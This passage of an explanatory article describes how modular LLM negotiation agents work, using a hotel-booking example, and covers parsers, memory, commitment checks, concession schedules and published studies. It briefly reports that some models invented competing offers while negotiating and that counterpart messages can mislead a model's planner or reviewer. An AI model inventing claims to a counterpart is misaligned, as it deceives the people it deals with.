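# Modular LLM negotiation agents: how they work and where they create safety risk

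## What is a modular negotiation agent?

A modular negotiation agent is software that bargains for a person or firm and divides the work among parts called modules, each with its own job, inputs and outputs. One module reads incoming messages, another keeps a record of the talks, and another picks the next offer. A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to a text prompt. In an LLM negotiation agent, an LLM runs at least one module and often several, and ordinary code runs the others.

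Suppose a traveller sends an agent to buy a hotel package listed at $1,050. The traveller is the client (lawyers and economists say "principal"), and the hotel's sales desk, which may be a person or another AI agent, is the counterpart. The client will pay at most $1,000, and the hotel will take no less than $910. Each figure is a reservation price, the worst price a party will accept, which is a maximum for a buyer and a minimum for a seller. The bargaining zone is the range that both would accept, here $910 to $1,000, and the two sides negotiate over how to split that $90. At $925 the client keeps $75 and the hotel $15, while at $990 the client keeps only $10.

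Both sides see the list price, but neither sees the other's reservation price, and each has good reason to keep its own private. A hotel that learned of the $1,000 ceiling could hold out for $999, so it matters which parts of the agent have access to the ceiling.

### One counteroffer from start to finish

A fairly complete agent has the following parts, though many real ones merge or omit some of them.

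| Module | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | The counterpart's message | Structured data, such as "counteroffer, $950" |
| Memory | Parsed messages, the agent's own moves, the client's instructions | The stored facts that other modules need at this step |
| Opponent model | The counterpart's moves so far | An estimate of its preferences, limits and reliability |
| Planner | The record, the estimate, the client's limits | A move: offer, accept, refuse or ask |
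| Prompt builder | Instructions, records, the chosen move | The text that a language model sees |
| Generator | That text | A message to the counterpart |
| Commitment check (always ordinary code) | A proposed deal and the client's fixed limits | A go-ahead or a stop |
| Tools | A tool call, which is a structured request from a model | An action by outside software: a search, a signature, a payment |

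Suppose the agent has offered $900 and the hotel replies that it could do $950, but only if the client books today. The parser turns that reply into three fields, which record the type of message (counteroffer), the price ($950) and the condition (book today). The planner works from those fields, so if the parser drops the condition, the planner evaluates $950 as an unconditional offer.

Memory stores the fields alongside the earlier moves. An LLM needs this help because it has no lasting record of its own to update. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025), the knowledge-based systems of the 1980s kept new facts that engineers gave them, whereas a fact in an LLM's prompt applies only to that session and doesn't change the model. The surrounding program therefore has to store the $950 and supply it again at later steps. The opponent model also uses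 the new price. The hotel's floor is probably no higher than $950, and it may well be lower, since the hotel has just come down $100 from its list price.

The planner compares the $950 offer with the ceiling. The offer is $50 below it, so the agent could accept, but a lower price may be possible. The planner uses a simple rule to choose a counteroffer: it splits the difference between the two latest offers, which gives ($900 + $950) / 2 = $925. Its output is just "counteroffer, $925", and the message itself is written later.

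Next the prompt builder assembles the text for the language model. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), which studies LLM agents haggling over a car, shows one way to do this. A system prompt, fixed at the start, gives the agent's role, its general strategy, the terms under negotiation with their valid ranges, and a block of preferences that marks some items as critical and others as flexible. A second prompt, which the program rebuilds every turn, adds the whole conversation, the current offer and a set of instructions. For the hotel agent, somebody has to decide whether to put the $1,000 in either prompt, since the generator can word an offer of $925 without it.

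The generator writes something like "Could you do $925? My client can book this afternoon." The hotel agrees. An LLM can only produce text, so to pay, it issues a tool call such as "pay, $925, hotel account", which outside software carries out. Before the payment goes through, the commitment check uses limits written in code to confirm that the price is $1,000 or less and that the package and dates are right.

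### Three ways to build it

Developers can build this agent in three different ways. The hotel could not tell them apart, because it receives a polite message with $925 in it each time, but they can differ in two ways that matter for safety. The first is whether the module that writes to the hotel can reveal the client's ceiling, which it cannot do if it never receives that number. The second is whether a module that has gone wrong can overspend the client's money, which it cannot do if the payment software blocks anything over the limit.

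The simplest agent is one model with one prompt. *AgreeMate* (Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally, 2024), a course project at the University of Maryland, built price negotiators this way. The model receives the conversation, the item, its own target price and the number of turns left. It returns a labelled action, such as "counter-price", and a matching message. Although the label makes the output look modular, the same model produces both the action and the message from the same text, so the design separates neither information nor authority. In an early attempt, the students fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model (trained it further on negotiation examples), and it constantly put its prompt and strategy into its messages. That model is very small, and a current one would presumably do this far less often, but only its training would keep the target price out of its messages.

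The students merged the modules because they thought the older modular designs made up for models that struggled with multi-step reasoning, whereas newer LLMs can plan and write at once. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey, adds that one model that does all the planning, tool calling and reasoning is simpler to develop and needs less coordination. Both arguments seem fair, but they concern performance and ease of development and have no bearing on who can see the ceiling.

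A developer can instead call a model several times in different roles, with one call planning, another writing, and perhaps another reviewing the draft. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* describes such roles coordinating through structured messages, shared memory, or a "blackboard", a common store that they all read and write. Using separate roles does not by itself keep information hidden. If the planning call leaves "ceiling $1,000, try $925" in a store that the writing call also reads, the ceiling is as exposed as it was with one prompt. Information stays separate only if the developer restricts what each role receives. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system with the necessary structure, built to explain automated plans to users. All its agents run on the same base model, GPT-4.1-mini, but each has its own list of inputs and must answer in a fixed data format.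 A negotiation agent built this way could keep the $1,000 ceiling from its writing role.

Separating roles is less effective at controlling what the agent is authorized to do. A reviewing model that approves payments can also be misled by the text it reads. If it shares a base model with the planner, a hotel message that misleads the planner may well mislead the reviewer too.

Models combined with ordinary code can go further, because the code can make any decisions that fit into rules. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of LLM negotiators, builds the negotiators' simulated counterpart this way. Code fixes the action and the price. A language model then receives a template with the role, the item, the conversation, the fixed move and tone cues, and it returns a data object whose only field is the message. The template has no slot for a reservation price. If a hotel-booking agent kept the ceiling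 out of its generator in the same way, the hotel could not extract it from the generator by asking questions.

The generator can still get the price wrong, because the template only instructs the model to repeat it exactly, and a model can fail to follow an instruction. If the generator writes $952 instead of $925, the agent makes an offer that the planner didn't choose. A careful developer therefore adds code that checks the price in the finished message against the planner's price before the message is sent.

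Code separates the authority to pay from the model when every payment has to pass the commitment check and the model has no other route to the client's account. Nothing the hotel writes can then raise the spending limit. But the code checks only the conditions someone has written into it, so a check on price alone would approve a $925 booking for the wrong week.

The separation can also erode. *HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025) describes a prototype for bank lending in which LLM agents talk with managers, auditors and customers while a conventional credit-scoring program makes the loan decision. But the design also turns staff requests made in conversation into new parameters for the credit program, and a model that can change a limit has authority over it, even if a separate program makes the loan decision.

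### Where the idea came from

Researchers split negotiating programs into parts well before LLMs existed, mostly for reasons other than keeping secrets or limiting an agent's spending.

*Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, by Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues, divides a negotiation agent into a bidding strategy, an opponent model and an acceptance condition (BOA), so that researchers can swap and test them one at a time. This addressed a problem with the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which ranked programs by their average result without showing which component was responsible for it. A program might predict its opponent's preferences very well and still do badly because it concedes too fast.

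These programs exchange complete offers as data, so they need no parser or generator. When an offer arrives, the agent first updates its history and its opponent model. The bidding strategy then produces a set of possible counteroffers that are about equally good for its own side and uses the opponent model to choose among them. Finally, the acceptance condition decides whether to accept the incoming offer or send the counteroffer. The agent prepares a counteroffer it might never send so that the acceptance condition can compare the two offers. For example, the hotel agent can compare the incoming $950 offer with the $925 it is about to ask for.

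Baarslag's team rebuilt most of the competition's agents from 2010 to 2012 in this form. They then kept each agent's bidding strategy and searched for a better opponent model and acceptance condition. Of 19 agents, 16 improved considerably. IAMcrazyHaggler rose from twelfth place to fourth with another agent's opponent model and a new acceptance condition. In general, a better acceptance condition helped more than a better opponent model.

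Some agents could not be split cleanly into modules during the rebuilding. CUHKAgent, the 2012 winner, shared so many variables between bidding and acceptance that Baarslag and colleagues detached only its bidding strategy. Two other agents behaved differently after the conversion because they had originally tested the incoming offer before preparing their own, and BOA reverses that order. These cases show that parts with separate names may still depend on each other through shared data or the order in which they run.

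BOA nevertheless became popular. *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (2022) dates it to 2014 and calls it a common framework for negotiating agents. *ChargingBoul* (2025) still lists the same three components as typical.

Agents that bargained in ordinary language needed other parts. For *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), He, Chen and colleagues collected 6,682 conversations in which pairs of people haggled over goods advertised on Craigslist. Some neural networks of the time learned such bargaining "end to end", taking in words and producing words. According to the paper, developers found the networks' strategy hard to control or interpret, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, tended to ruin their language.

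Their solution was a system with a parser, a manager and a generator. The parser uses keyword rules to reduce each message to a coarse act, such as propose(price=150). The manager acts as the planner. It picks the next act from fewer than ten types, based on past acts and the scenario, without access to the wording of the messages. The generator retrieves a suitable sentence from past human dialogues and fills in the price.

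The modular design improved the language but not the strategy. When He and colleagues trained an end-to-end bot purely for its own gain, three sentences made up 81.6% of everything it wrote, and the people who chatted with it rated its human-likeness 1.7 out of 5. A modular bot with the same goal scored 2.8, but it would not compromise, annoyed its partners and closed a deal in only 22% of chats.

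The bot that people rated most human-like on this task, at 3.6, was a hybrid. A learned model chose the type of move, and hand-written rules set the price. The rules split the difference on counteroffers and rejected any offer worse than the bot's bottom line. That last rule is a precursor of the commitment check, and it protects the client only if the bottom line is set correctly. He and colleagues set a buyer's bottom line at the listing price. With that setting, the hotel agent would follow the rule and still accept $1,050, which is $50 over its client's ceiling.

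### Where such agents work in 2026

The clearest commercial use is procurement, where firms buy from their suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale and that the terms are binding.

*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025), which draws on more than six years of research into such systems, reports that the three companies delegate to different degrees. At Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone used a system for maintenance and operations contracts that the paper classes as semi-autonomous, meaning that people keep the critical decisions. Walmart's system negotiates replenishment terms for low-margin goods that the company buys often, and no human approves the result. The amount of human approval does not determine how the software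 works inside. An agent's limits can be set in code or in a prompt, whether it is fully autonomous or closely supervised.

Figures on volume come largely from the companies that sell the software. Pactum, which lists Walmart as a customer, claims to serve more than 50 large enterprises with $55 billion of spending "under management", and to have run over 2,500 autonomous negotiations at Honeywell. Agents may not have negotiated all of that spending, so the Honeywell count is probably more informative. The practice dates back to at least 2023, when Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* relayed Pactum's claim that its chatbot had handled talks with 2,000 Walmart suppliers at once, with average savings of 3%.

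Consumer shopping agents, which buy but do not haggle, are a simpler example of limits set outside the model. According to The Indian Express' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, Walmart has announced "Agent Profiles", which will roll out the month after the announcement. Shoppers will be able to authorise a particular AI agent, set a spending limit or require approval for each transaction, and revoke the agent's access at any time. Walmart also bars the agents from payment card data. The hotel client would want similar controls, because a $1,000 limit enforced by the seller's or the bank's own systems holds whatever text the model produces.

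## How does the agent take in its client's wishes and the other side's messages?

A $1,000 spending limit protects the hotel client only if it is the right limit. The agent has to get that figure from the client, usually through a conversation or a form. Its other main input is the hotel's messages. Both tend to arrive as ordinary language, which some module has to turn into data before the planner or the commitment check can use it. Mistakes in this conversion are easy to miss because later modules usually work from the data and not from the original words.

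### From the client's words to a record

An agent needs to know its client's limits, preferences and priorities. A limit rules a deal out, as a price above $1,000 does. Preferences rank the deals that remain. Priorities concern trade-offs, for instance how much more the client would pay for a quieter room. Suppose the traveller answers a few questions and the agent stores the answers like this:

| The client's answer | What the agent stores | What goes missing |
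|---|---|---|
| "A thousand at most, with breakfast." | Maximum price: $1,000 | That the $1,000 has to cover breakfast |
| "A quiet room if possible." | Quiet room: preferred | How much extra the client would pay for one |
| "I could move the dates for a real saving." | Dates: flexible | By how many days, and for what saving |

The entries in the middle column are accurate but incomplete. If the hotel offers a quiet room for $30 more, the planner can't tell from "preferred" whether to take it. It could decide if it had a dollar value. If quiet is worth $40 to the client, for example, paying the $30 surcharge leaves the client $10 better off. But few people have such a figure ready, and some will only find out what quiet is worth to them when a hotel offers it at a price. The gap in the first row is more dangerous, because the commitment check will compare prices with the stored maximum and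 has no other record of what the client said.

A form avoids some of this. The developer can give it one box for the maximum total and another for what the total must include, and code can reject a blank. Forms are worse at capturing tastes. Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues point out in *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks* that ratings and clicks record what a person chose but not why. If the client gave a hotel four stars, the agent can't tell whether they liked the quiet or the swimming pool, so the rating is a poor guide to the next hotel. Preferences for single items also may not add up to preferences for sets. For example, a client might want breakfast or a kitchenette but have little use for both.

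Cruz and colleagues compared two ways of predicting people's choices on six large datasets from Amazon and the book site Goodreads. Collaborative filtering learns from the recorded choices of many users, while GPT-5, with no training for the task, used only item descriptions and the user's own past reviews. GPT-5 did about as well as collaborative filtering trained on roughly a million interactions. The researchers' explanation is that reviews describe characteristics many items share, while a click records a single choice. Combining reviews with recorded choices worked better than using either alone. The study didn't involve negotiation, and years of reviews probably contain more information than a short interview. Still, the results suggest using a form to collect the client's limits and a conversation to learn their tastes.

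In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, Claude first interviewed each person about items, asking prices and negotiation style. The answers shaped the system prompt of that person's agent. One participant ended up with a duplicate of a snowboard they already owned, according to Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money*. Asking participants what they already owned might have prevented this.

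### How much does a five-minute chat reveal?

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel published on September 24, measured how well an agent represents someone after a short chat. Employees in six offices (201 people, according to Clubic's French news report *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*) each brought a book to give away. Each person chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and a Claude agent then pitched their book on an open trading floor and haggled with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to take home a summer read they would enjoy. The participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could compare each person's ranking with the agent's.

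The agent and the person ranked the same ten books, and they agreed on which book was better in 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45. An agent that ranked the books at random would agree on 22 or 23 pairs on average. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which seems fair, since taste in books is hard to guess. But it is only about five pairs better than chance, and the agents had to trade using what they had learned from those chats.

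Anthropic reports that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their participants. It then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Clubic reports that half of the agents were told to be "ruthless", while the other half also had to make sure everyone left with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. But ruthlessness added only 0.02 points to an agent's score, while running on Opus instead of Haiku, a smaller Claude model, added 0.12.

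According to Clubic, that score is based on Claude's ranking of the books, so it measures how well an agent obtained what Claude inferred the person would like. An agent could score highly and still get a book that the person would have ranked near the bottom. If Claude's ranking is wrong, better bargaining doesn't correct it and may make the agent more likely to get the wrong book.

The stakes were also low, since colleagues were swapping books they already wanted to give away. The hotel client can state a price ceiling outright, so the agent doesn't need to infer it from small talk. The agent may still have to infer the preference for a quiet room and the flexibility on dates, as with the preferences for books.

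### From the counterpart's words to data

The agent can ask its client to fill in a form, but it usually can't control how the hotel words its messages. Keyword rules like those in the 2018 Craigslist system can parse these messages because, as Chatterjee and colleagues note, coarse types such as "counter" or "vague-price" don't have to capture a sentence's whole meaning. The rules always parse the same message the same way, and a developer can find the rule that caused an error. But the parser can lose information even when it follows its rules correctly. If the hotel wrote "I could do 950 if breakfast is separate," the parser would probably reduce that to counter(price=950), because the act has a slot for a price and none for breakfast.

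A language model can keep the condition if the developer provides a field for it. The developer writes a schema, a fixed list of fields and the kind of value each may hold, such as a message type from a short list, a price as a number, and a list of conditions. The model receives the message and the schema and returns the completed fields. Ordinary code then checks the result against the schema. If the price field holds the words "around 950", or the message type isn't on the list, the code rejects the result and can ask the model to try again. The code checks only the form, so it accepts a result even if the model writes 905 instead of 950 or leaves the list of conditions empty.

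The developer can also leave out the parser. Chatterjee and colleagues did this in AgreeMate, partly to find out whether an LLM could do a dedicated parser's work. Their model had to infer the prices and the state of the talks from the text alone. They ran Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters against one another on 30 Craigslist scenarios, with a limit of 15 turns. Larger models generally reached agreement more often, in fewer turns and at fairer prices, although pairings with the 8-billion-parameter model closed unusually few deals.

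In some runs, the models wrote out their reasoning first, which made the prices much less fair. On the students' scale, a price midway between the two sides' targets scores 1, a price at either target scores 0, and a price outside that range scores below 0. The average fell from 0.30 to −0.44, so many of these deals were at prices that one side should have found very unattractive. We can't tell from the score whether the model misread the other side or planned badly, because a single model did both jobs at once.

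For the same reason, AgreeMate doesn't show whether dropping the parser was a good idea. The students didn't run the same models with a parser for comparison or count misreadings. Their printed transcripts are more informative. In one, two 3-billion-parameter models haggle over a car charger until the buyer offers $8 and the seller replies that it would "rather get it for $8". The buyer repeats that it can do $8, and after the fifteenth turn the program records a rejection with no price. Most people would call that a deal, but the program presumably needed an "accept" label, and neither model had produced one.

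In another transcript, the seller gives $9 as the lowest price it would want, and the buyer offers $9.50. The seller then asks for $10, and the two never agree. Ordinary code could have prevented this by storing the $9 in a price field and checking that the buyer's next bid didn't exceed it. But no parser could handle some other messages, such as a buyer's "I can do 7, but I have to pay you $1 of that."

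These models were small even for 2024, and current ones would presumably write fewer such sentences. The mistake that lost the $8 deal could still happen, because even a fluent model can agree in its message and attach the wrong label.

### Messages that arrive as data

An agent can skip much of the parsing if both sides send structured data. In *LLM-X*, Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026) propose an exchange on which personal agents negotiate through messages that each have a declared type and the fields for that type. A call for proposals opens a round and sets a deadline. An offer contains a value, a timestamp and conditions. An accept or a reject contains the decision and the identifier of the message it answers, and an acknowledgement confirms delivery. A gateway checks the sender's credentials and compares each message with its schema before passing it on.

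On such an exchange, the traveller's agent could send one call for proposals to several hotels, collect their offers and accept one by its identifier, which ties the acceptance to specific terms. In the car charger talks, a seller who wanted the $8 would have had to send an accept message citing the buyer's offer, and the record would have shown a deal. LLM-X also supports two-party haggling, in which each counterproposal has fields for its terms, how long it stays valid and the conditions of acceptance. The hotel's earlier demand that the client book today would fit in these fields, so the agent would not need to parse it.

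Lorenzoni and colleagues tested the exchange with 5, 9 and 12 agents responding to one initiator. Over twelve hours with 12 agents, it handled 806 rounds and 9,672 offers with an average delay of about 6 milliseconds, which is good evidence that the message system can carry the traffic. The tests provide no evidence about parsing, because the agents were Python scripts and none had to interpret a sentence. The tests also barely covered acceptance. In the two-minute runs under the strictest policy, in which the initiator waits for all the offers before deciding, the logs contain no accepts or rejects.

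The paper argues that live language models could replace the scripts without any change to the protocol, with automatic retries when a model's output doesn't fit the schema. That is probably right about the format, but a model would still have to choose what type of message to send. If the hotel's offer was supposed to exclude breakfast but its model sent an offer of $950 with no conditions, the gateway would deliver it. Typed messages also help only where both sides use them, and a sales desk that answers by email will still write in ordinary sentences.

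### "I could do 950 if breakfast is separate"

Suppose the agent has offered $900 for the package with breakfast, and the hotel sends that reply. The listed price of $1,050 includes breakfast. Guests who buy breakfast separately pay $60 for the whole stay, though the message doesn't mention this. A language-model parser might record the reply in any of these ways:

| Reading | What the parser stores | What the agent does next | Does a schema check catch the error? |
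|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Accept, $950 | Treats the deal as closed and prepares to pay | Only if an accept must cite an offer, and the parser leaves that field empty |
| Total price | Offer, $950, no conditions | Accepts or counters as if breakfast were included | No |
| Conditional offer | Offer, $950, breakfast not included | Asks what breakfast costs, then compares totals | There is no error to catch |

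"I could do 950" sounds a little like agreement, and the worst outcome follows if the parser treats it that way. Memory records a closed deal, so the planner has nothing left to decide. The agent prepares to pay $950, which passes the commitment check because it is below $1,000, and the payment goes through even though nobody has agreed on the terms.

A rule that every accept must cite an offer would help, because the agent has never offered $950. But the parser could cite the agent's $900 offer, and its output would still pass a schema check. To catch this, code has to look up the cited offer in memory and compare its price with the price in the accept.

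The total-price reading is harder to catch because an offer of $950 without conditions is an ordinary message. If the agent accepts it, the client pays $950 + $60 = $1,010, which is $10 over the ceiling. The commitment check still approves the deal because the stored limit is just "maximum price: $1,000". The interview omitted what the client said about breakfast, and the parser omitted what the hotel said about it. If either record had been complete, the agent would have had a reason to stop and ask.

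Haggling on this reading also costs the client money. The agent splits the difference between $900 and $950 and asks for $925. The hotel has already taken breakfast out, so it understands this as $925 without breakfast, and the client would pay $985 in all. An agent that read the message correctly and knew that breakfast costs $60 would treat the hotel's offer as $1,010 with breakfast. The midpoint between that and $900 is $955, so the agent would ask for $895 without breakfast. If the hotel would have agreed to either request, the misreading costs the client $30.

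The opponent model is also wrong. The client's real total has fallen by only $40, from $1,050 to $1,010, but an agent that reads the quoted price as the total calculates a $100 drop from the list price. This suggests that the hotel could go much lower, so the agent may hold out too long and lose the room.

Even if the parser reads the offer as conditional, "separate" is ambiguous. It probably means that breakfast costs extra, but it could mean that the hotel will put breakfast on a second bill, or that the package no longer includes any. The parser therefore needs a way to record doubt, such as a required breakfast field with the values "included", "not included" and "unclear". The schema check will then reject any result that omits the value, although it can't verify that the parser picked the right one. When the value is "unclear", the planner can send one extra message to ask the hotel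 whether the $950 excludes breakfast and what breakfast would cost. Developers can't foresee everything a hotel might mention, so it also makes sense to store the original sentence next to the fields, where a later module or a person can check it. This assumes that the hotel is honest, and a counterpart that words its messages to mislead the parser is a harder problem.

Sometimes the missing information is about the client's wishes. The hotel may say that breakfast costs $60 when the agent has no record of whether the client's $1,000 ceiling has to cover it. The agent then has to guess or ask the client. Clubic, relaying a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, writes that Anthropic is trying to work out when an agent should check with its user during a negotiation. An agent that asks about everything saves its client little work. The hotel agent could reasonably ask only when an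 item missing from the record, such as the $60 breakfast, could push the total past the ceiling.

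## How does it decide what to offer and when to accept?

In the earlier examples, the planner answered the hotel's offer with the midpoint of the two latest offers. That rule is easy to program, but it lets the hotel raise the agent's offer by opening higher. If the agent opens at $800 and the hotel lists the package at $1,050, the midpoint is $925. If the hotel lists the same package at $1,150, the midpoint is $975, even though the hotel would still take $910. A better planner bases its offers on something the hotel doesn't control, and it also needs a rule for when to accept.

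### Conceding on a schedule

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, proposed that an agent concede according to the time it has left. Their agents don't know the other side's preferences, or even whether a deal is possible, so the rule needs only the agent's own limits and a clock. For a buyer that bargains over price alone, it comes down to this:

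offer in round t = opening offer + (ceiling − opening offer) × (t / T)^(1/β)

T is the last round before the deadline, and β (beta) sets how quickly the buyer concedes. With β = 1, the offer rises by the same amount every round. A β below 1 keeps the offer near the opening until late in the talks, which Faratin and colleagues call a Boulware tactic. A β above 1 makes most of the concessions early, and they call this buyer a conceder. In round T, every buyer offers its ceiling.

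Suppose the hotel agent opens at $800, has a $1,000 ceiling and can make ten more offers. A slow conceder with β = 0.5 squares the fraction of time used, so by round 5 it has given up (5/10)² = 25% of its $200 range and offers $850. A fast conceder with β = 2 takes the square root of that fraction, so by round 5 it has given up 71% of the range and offers $941. The last column shows a hotel that lowers its price from list to floor in equal steps of $14.

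| Round | Slow buyer (β = 0.5) | Fast buyer (β = 2) | Hotel's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $800 | $800 | $1,050 |
| 1 | $802 | $863 | $1,036 |
| 2 | $808 | $889 | $1,022 |
| 3 | $818 | $909.54 | $1,008 |
| 4 | $832 | $926 | $994 |
| 5 | $850 | $941 | $980 |
| 6 | $872 | $955 | $966 |
| 7 | $898 | $967 | $952 |
| 8 | $928 | $979 | $938 |
| 9 | $962 | $990 | $924 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $910 |

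The fast buyer misses the hotel's $910 floor by 46 cents in round 3, then passes it in round 4 with an offer of $926. The slow buyer first passes it in round 8, with $928. So if the hotel accepts the first offer at or above its floor, conceding slowly saves the client nothing, because the slow buyer's late steps are large and it goes from $898 to $928 in one step.

Holding out saves the buyer money when the hotel is lowering its price too. Under the acceptance rule of Faratin and colleagues, the agent accepts an offer that is at least as good for its client as the counteroffer it is about to send. Suppose the hotel answers each of the buyer's offers with the price in the last column. After round 6 the hotel asks for $966, and the fast buyer accepts because its next offer would be $967. The slow buyer continues until round 8, when the hotel asks for $938. Its next offer would be $962, so it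 accepts and pays $28 less than the fast buyer. But if someone else books the room after round 7, when the slow buyer has offered no more than $898, its client is left without a room.

A hotel that knows the deadline can exploit a schedule by waiting for the full $1,000. Partly for this reason, Faratin and colleagues also describe tactics that imitate the other side's concessions, and they let an agent take a weighted average of several tactics. In round 6, the slow schedule gives an offer of $872. The hotel has just come down by $14, so imitation adds $14 to the agent's last offer of $850, which gives $864. If the schedule counts three times as much as imitation, the agent offers $870.

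One way to choose β is to calculate it from the room to bargain, as Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026) do in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*. For brokers who hire trucking firms, they set β to 3 divided by the percentage gap between the broker's lowest rate and its target. A 1% gap gives β = 3, so the broker concedes quickly, while a 15% gap gives β = 0.2, so the broker holds out. The 3 is a judgement about freight and doesn't transfer well. The hotel agent's range of $800 to $1,000 is a 25% gap, so β would be 0.12, and the agent would still be offering $883 in round 9.

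Nguyen and colleagues also handle limits that change during the talks. Suppose the fast buyer has offered $926 in round 4, and the client then lowers the ceiling to $950. On the new curve the next offer is $906, $20 less than the last one, and they argue that truckers read this as bad faith. They instead find the place on the new curve that matches the last offer and continue from there, which makes the next offer $934.

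With this method, the agent never takes an offer back. If the client lowers the ceiling to $920, the agent would still stand by its $926 offer. This is harmless in the freight design, because the curve ends at a target and a separate hard maximum lies above it. But if a developer put the client's real ceiling at the end of the curve, the agent would keep offering $6 more than the client will pay.

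### Splitting the decision between code and a model

A schedule works well for one number. But the hotel package also includes dates, a room type and breakfast, and the hotel's messages contain hints that a formula can't process. Developers have therefore tried several ways to combine code with a language model.

| Design | What the model decides | Last word on the offer | If the model ignores the code |
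|---|---|---|---|
| Code sets the price | The wording | Code | The message may state a price that differs from the recorded offer |
| The model steers a solver | The solver's settings and ratings of its results | A fixed scoring formula | With no solver call there are no offers to score |
| The model consults a strategy tool | Which strategy to ask for, and the final move | The model | The model's own offer goes out |

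The freight system belongs in the top row. A formula computes every offer and determines when to accept. The model, if there is one, only translates between numbers and sentences. The simulated counterpart in *TERMS-Bench* works the same way.

Checking the price in the finished message doesn't catch invented claims. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) measured how several small OpenAI models concede and found that some made up alternatives to the deal, o4-mini most of all. If the hotel agent's generator writes "another hotel has offered us $880", the $925 price is still correct, so the message passes the check.

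*ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) gives the model more to do. Its agents divided three kinds of camping supplies, which were worth different numbers of points to each side. GPT-4o made the decisions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini kept track of the partner's priorities. On each turn, the agent first classifies the partner's latest move as generous if the partner asks for fewer points than last time, or greedy if the partner asks for more.

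GPT-4o then chooses two settings for a linear-programming solver, which is ordinary software that finds the highest value of a weighted sum within given limits. One setting caps the agent's own score. The other, λ (lambda), controls how much the partner's score matters, and the solver looks for the division that maximises:

own score + (1 − λ) × partner's score

Suppose one division gives the agent 28 points and its partner 10, and a second gives them 24 and 18. Against greedy partners, GPT-4o typically set λ near 0.9, so the solver scores the divisions at 28 + 0.1 × 10 = 29 and 24 + 0.1 × 18 = 25.8 and ranks the first higher. Against generous partners, it set λ near 0.3, which raises the scores to 28 + 0.7 × 10 = 35 and 24 + 0.7 × 18 = 36.6, so the second ranks higher.

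The estimate of the partner's priorities may be wrong, so the program repeats the calculation with nearby settings and keeps the best candidates. A language model simulating the partner rates how acceptable each one is. The model also picks one of nine bargaining tactics and ranks the candidates by how well they fit it. The agent adds the two ratings using fixed weights and proposes the candidate with the highest total. Fixed rules also determine when the talks end. The agent accepts an offer that scores at least as well as its own latest one. It walks away after three turns without a concession, or if the partner twice offers less than the agent could get elsewhere and has ignored a warning.

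The solver protects against arithmetic errors. Kwon and colleagues saw a partner model without a solver propose more items than existed, and sometimes propose or accept a division worse for itself than what the other agent had offered. But the solver can't check whether λ is right, so if GPT-4o mistakes a greedy partner for a generous one, the solver will make a soft offer even though its arithmetic is correct.

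In 100 simulated negotiations with a GPT-4o partner, the agent's agreements were worth 24.31 points on average, against 20.75 for the same agent without ASTRA. It also walked away from 16% of the negotiations, compared with 4% without ASTRA. Across all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, it averaged 21.22 points against 20.12, and the two sides' combined score fell from about 36.5 to 34.2. When a prompt made the partner greedy, 85% of the negotiations ended in a walk-away. A client using this agent to book hotel rooms could expect better prices but would more often end up without a room.

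The simulated partner seems worth having. When Kwon and colleagues gave the partner's rating no weight, the agent walked away 31% of the time, compared with 11% at the best weights they found. But the rates in between vary without a clear pattern, so the exact weights probably mean little.

*Strategic Tool Enhanced AI Agent for Multi-Issue Negotiation (Student Abstract)* (Kitashima, Higa and Fujita, AAAI 2026) describes an agent in which the model makes the final decision on each move. The agent's tool contains five strategies: slow, steady and fast concession, and two kinds of tit-for-tat. On each turn the model has to call the tool, name a strategy and read the recommendation. If it produces a move without calling the tool, the program makes it try again until it does. The model then writes the offer or acceptance itself and is free to disregard the recommendation. The paper doesn't report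 how often it did so.

The agents bargained over six issues with five options each, against nine conventional negotiating programs. On a scale from 0 to 1, o4-mini averaged 0.628 with the tool and 0.542 without it. Kitashima and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer early concessions and less pointless stubbornness. Against one program, AgentGG, o4-mini's score rose from 0.376 to 0.628. The result still depends heavily on the model when the model makes the final decision. GPT-4.1 mini averaged only 0.422 with the same tool, below o4-mini's average without it.

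### Knowing what the other side wants

A planner must also use what the agent has learned about the counterpart. If the hotel cares a lot about filling Sunday nights and the client barely minds which night they arrive, the agent should offer Sunday and ask for a lower price in return. This requires an accurate opponent model and a planner that can turn its information into a trade.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, a 2026 study from Salesforce, tested whether language models take that second step. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, negotiated a car purchase over ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. The researchers drew each side's priorities at random. They gave a ranked summary of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations in each of these four conditions. Each side's score runs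 from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal contract.

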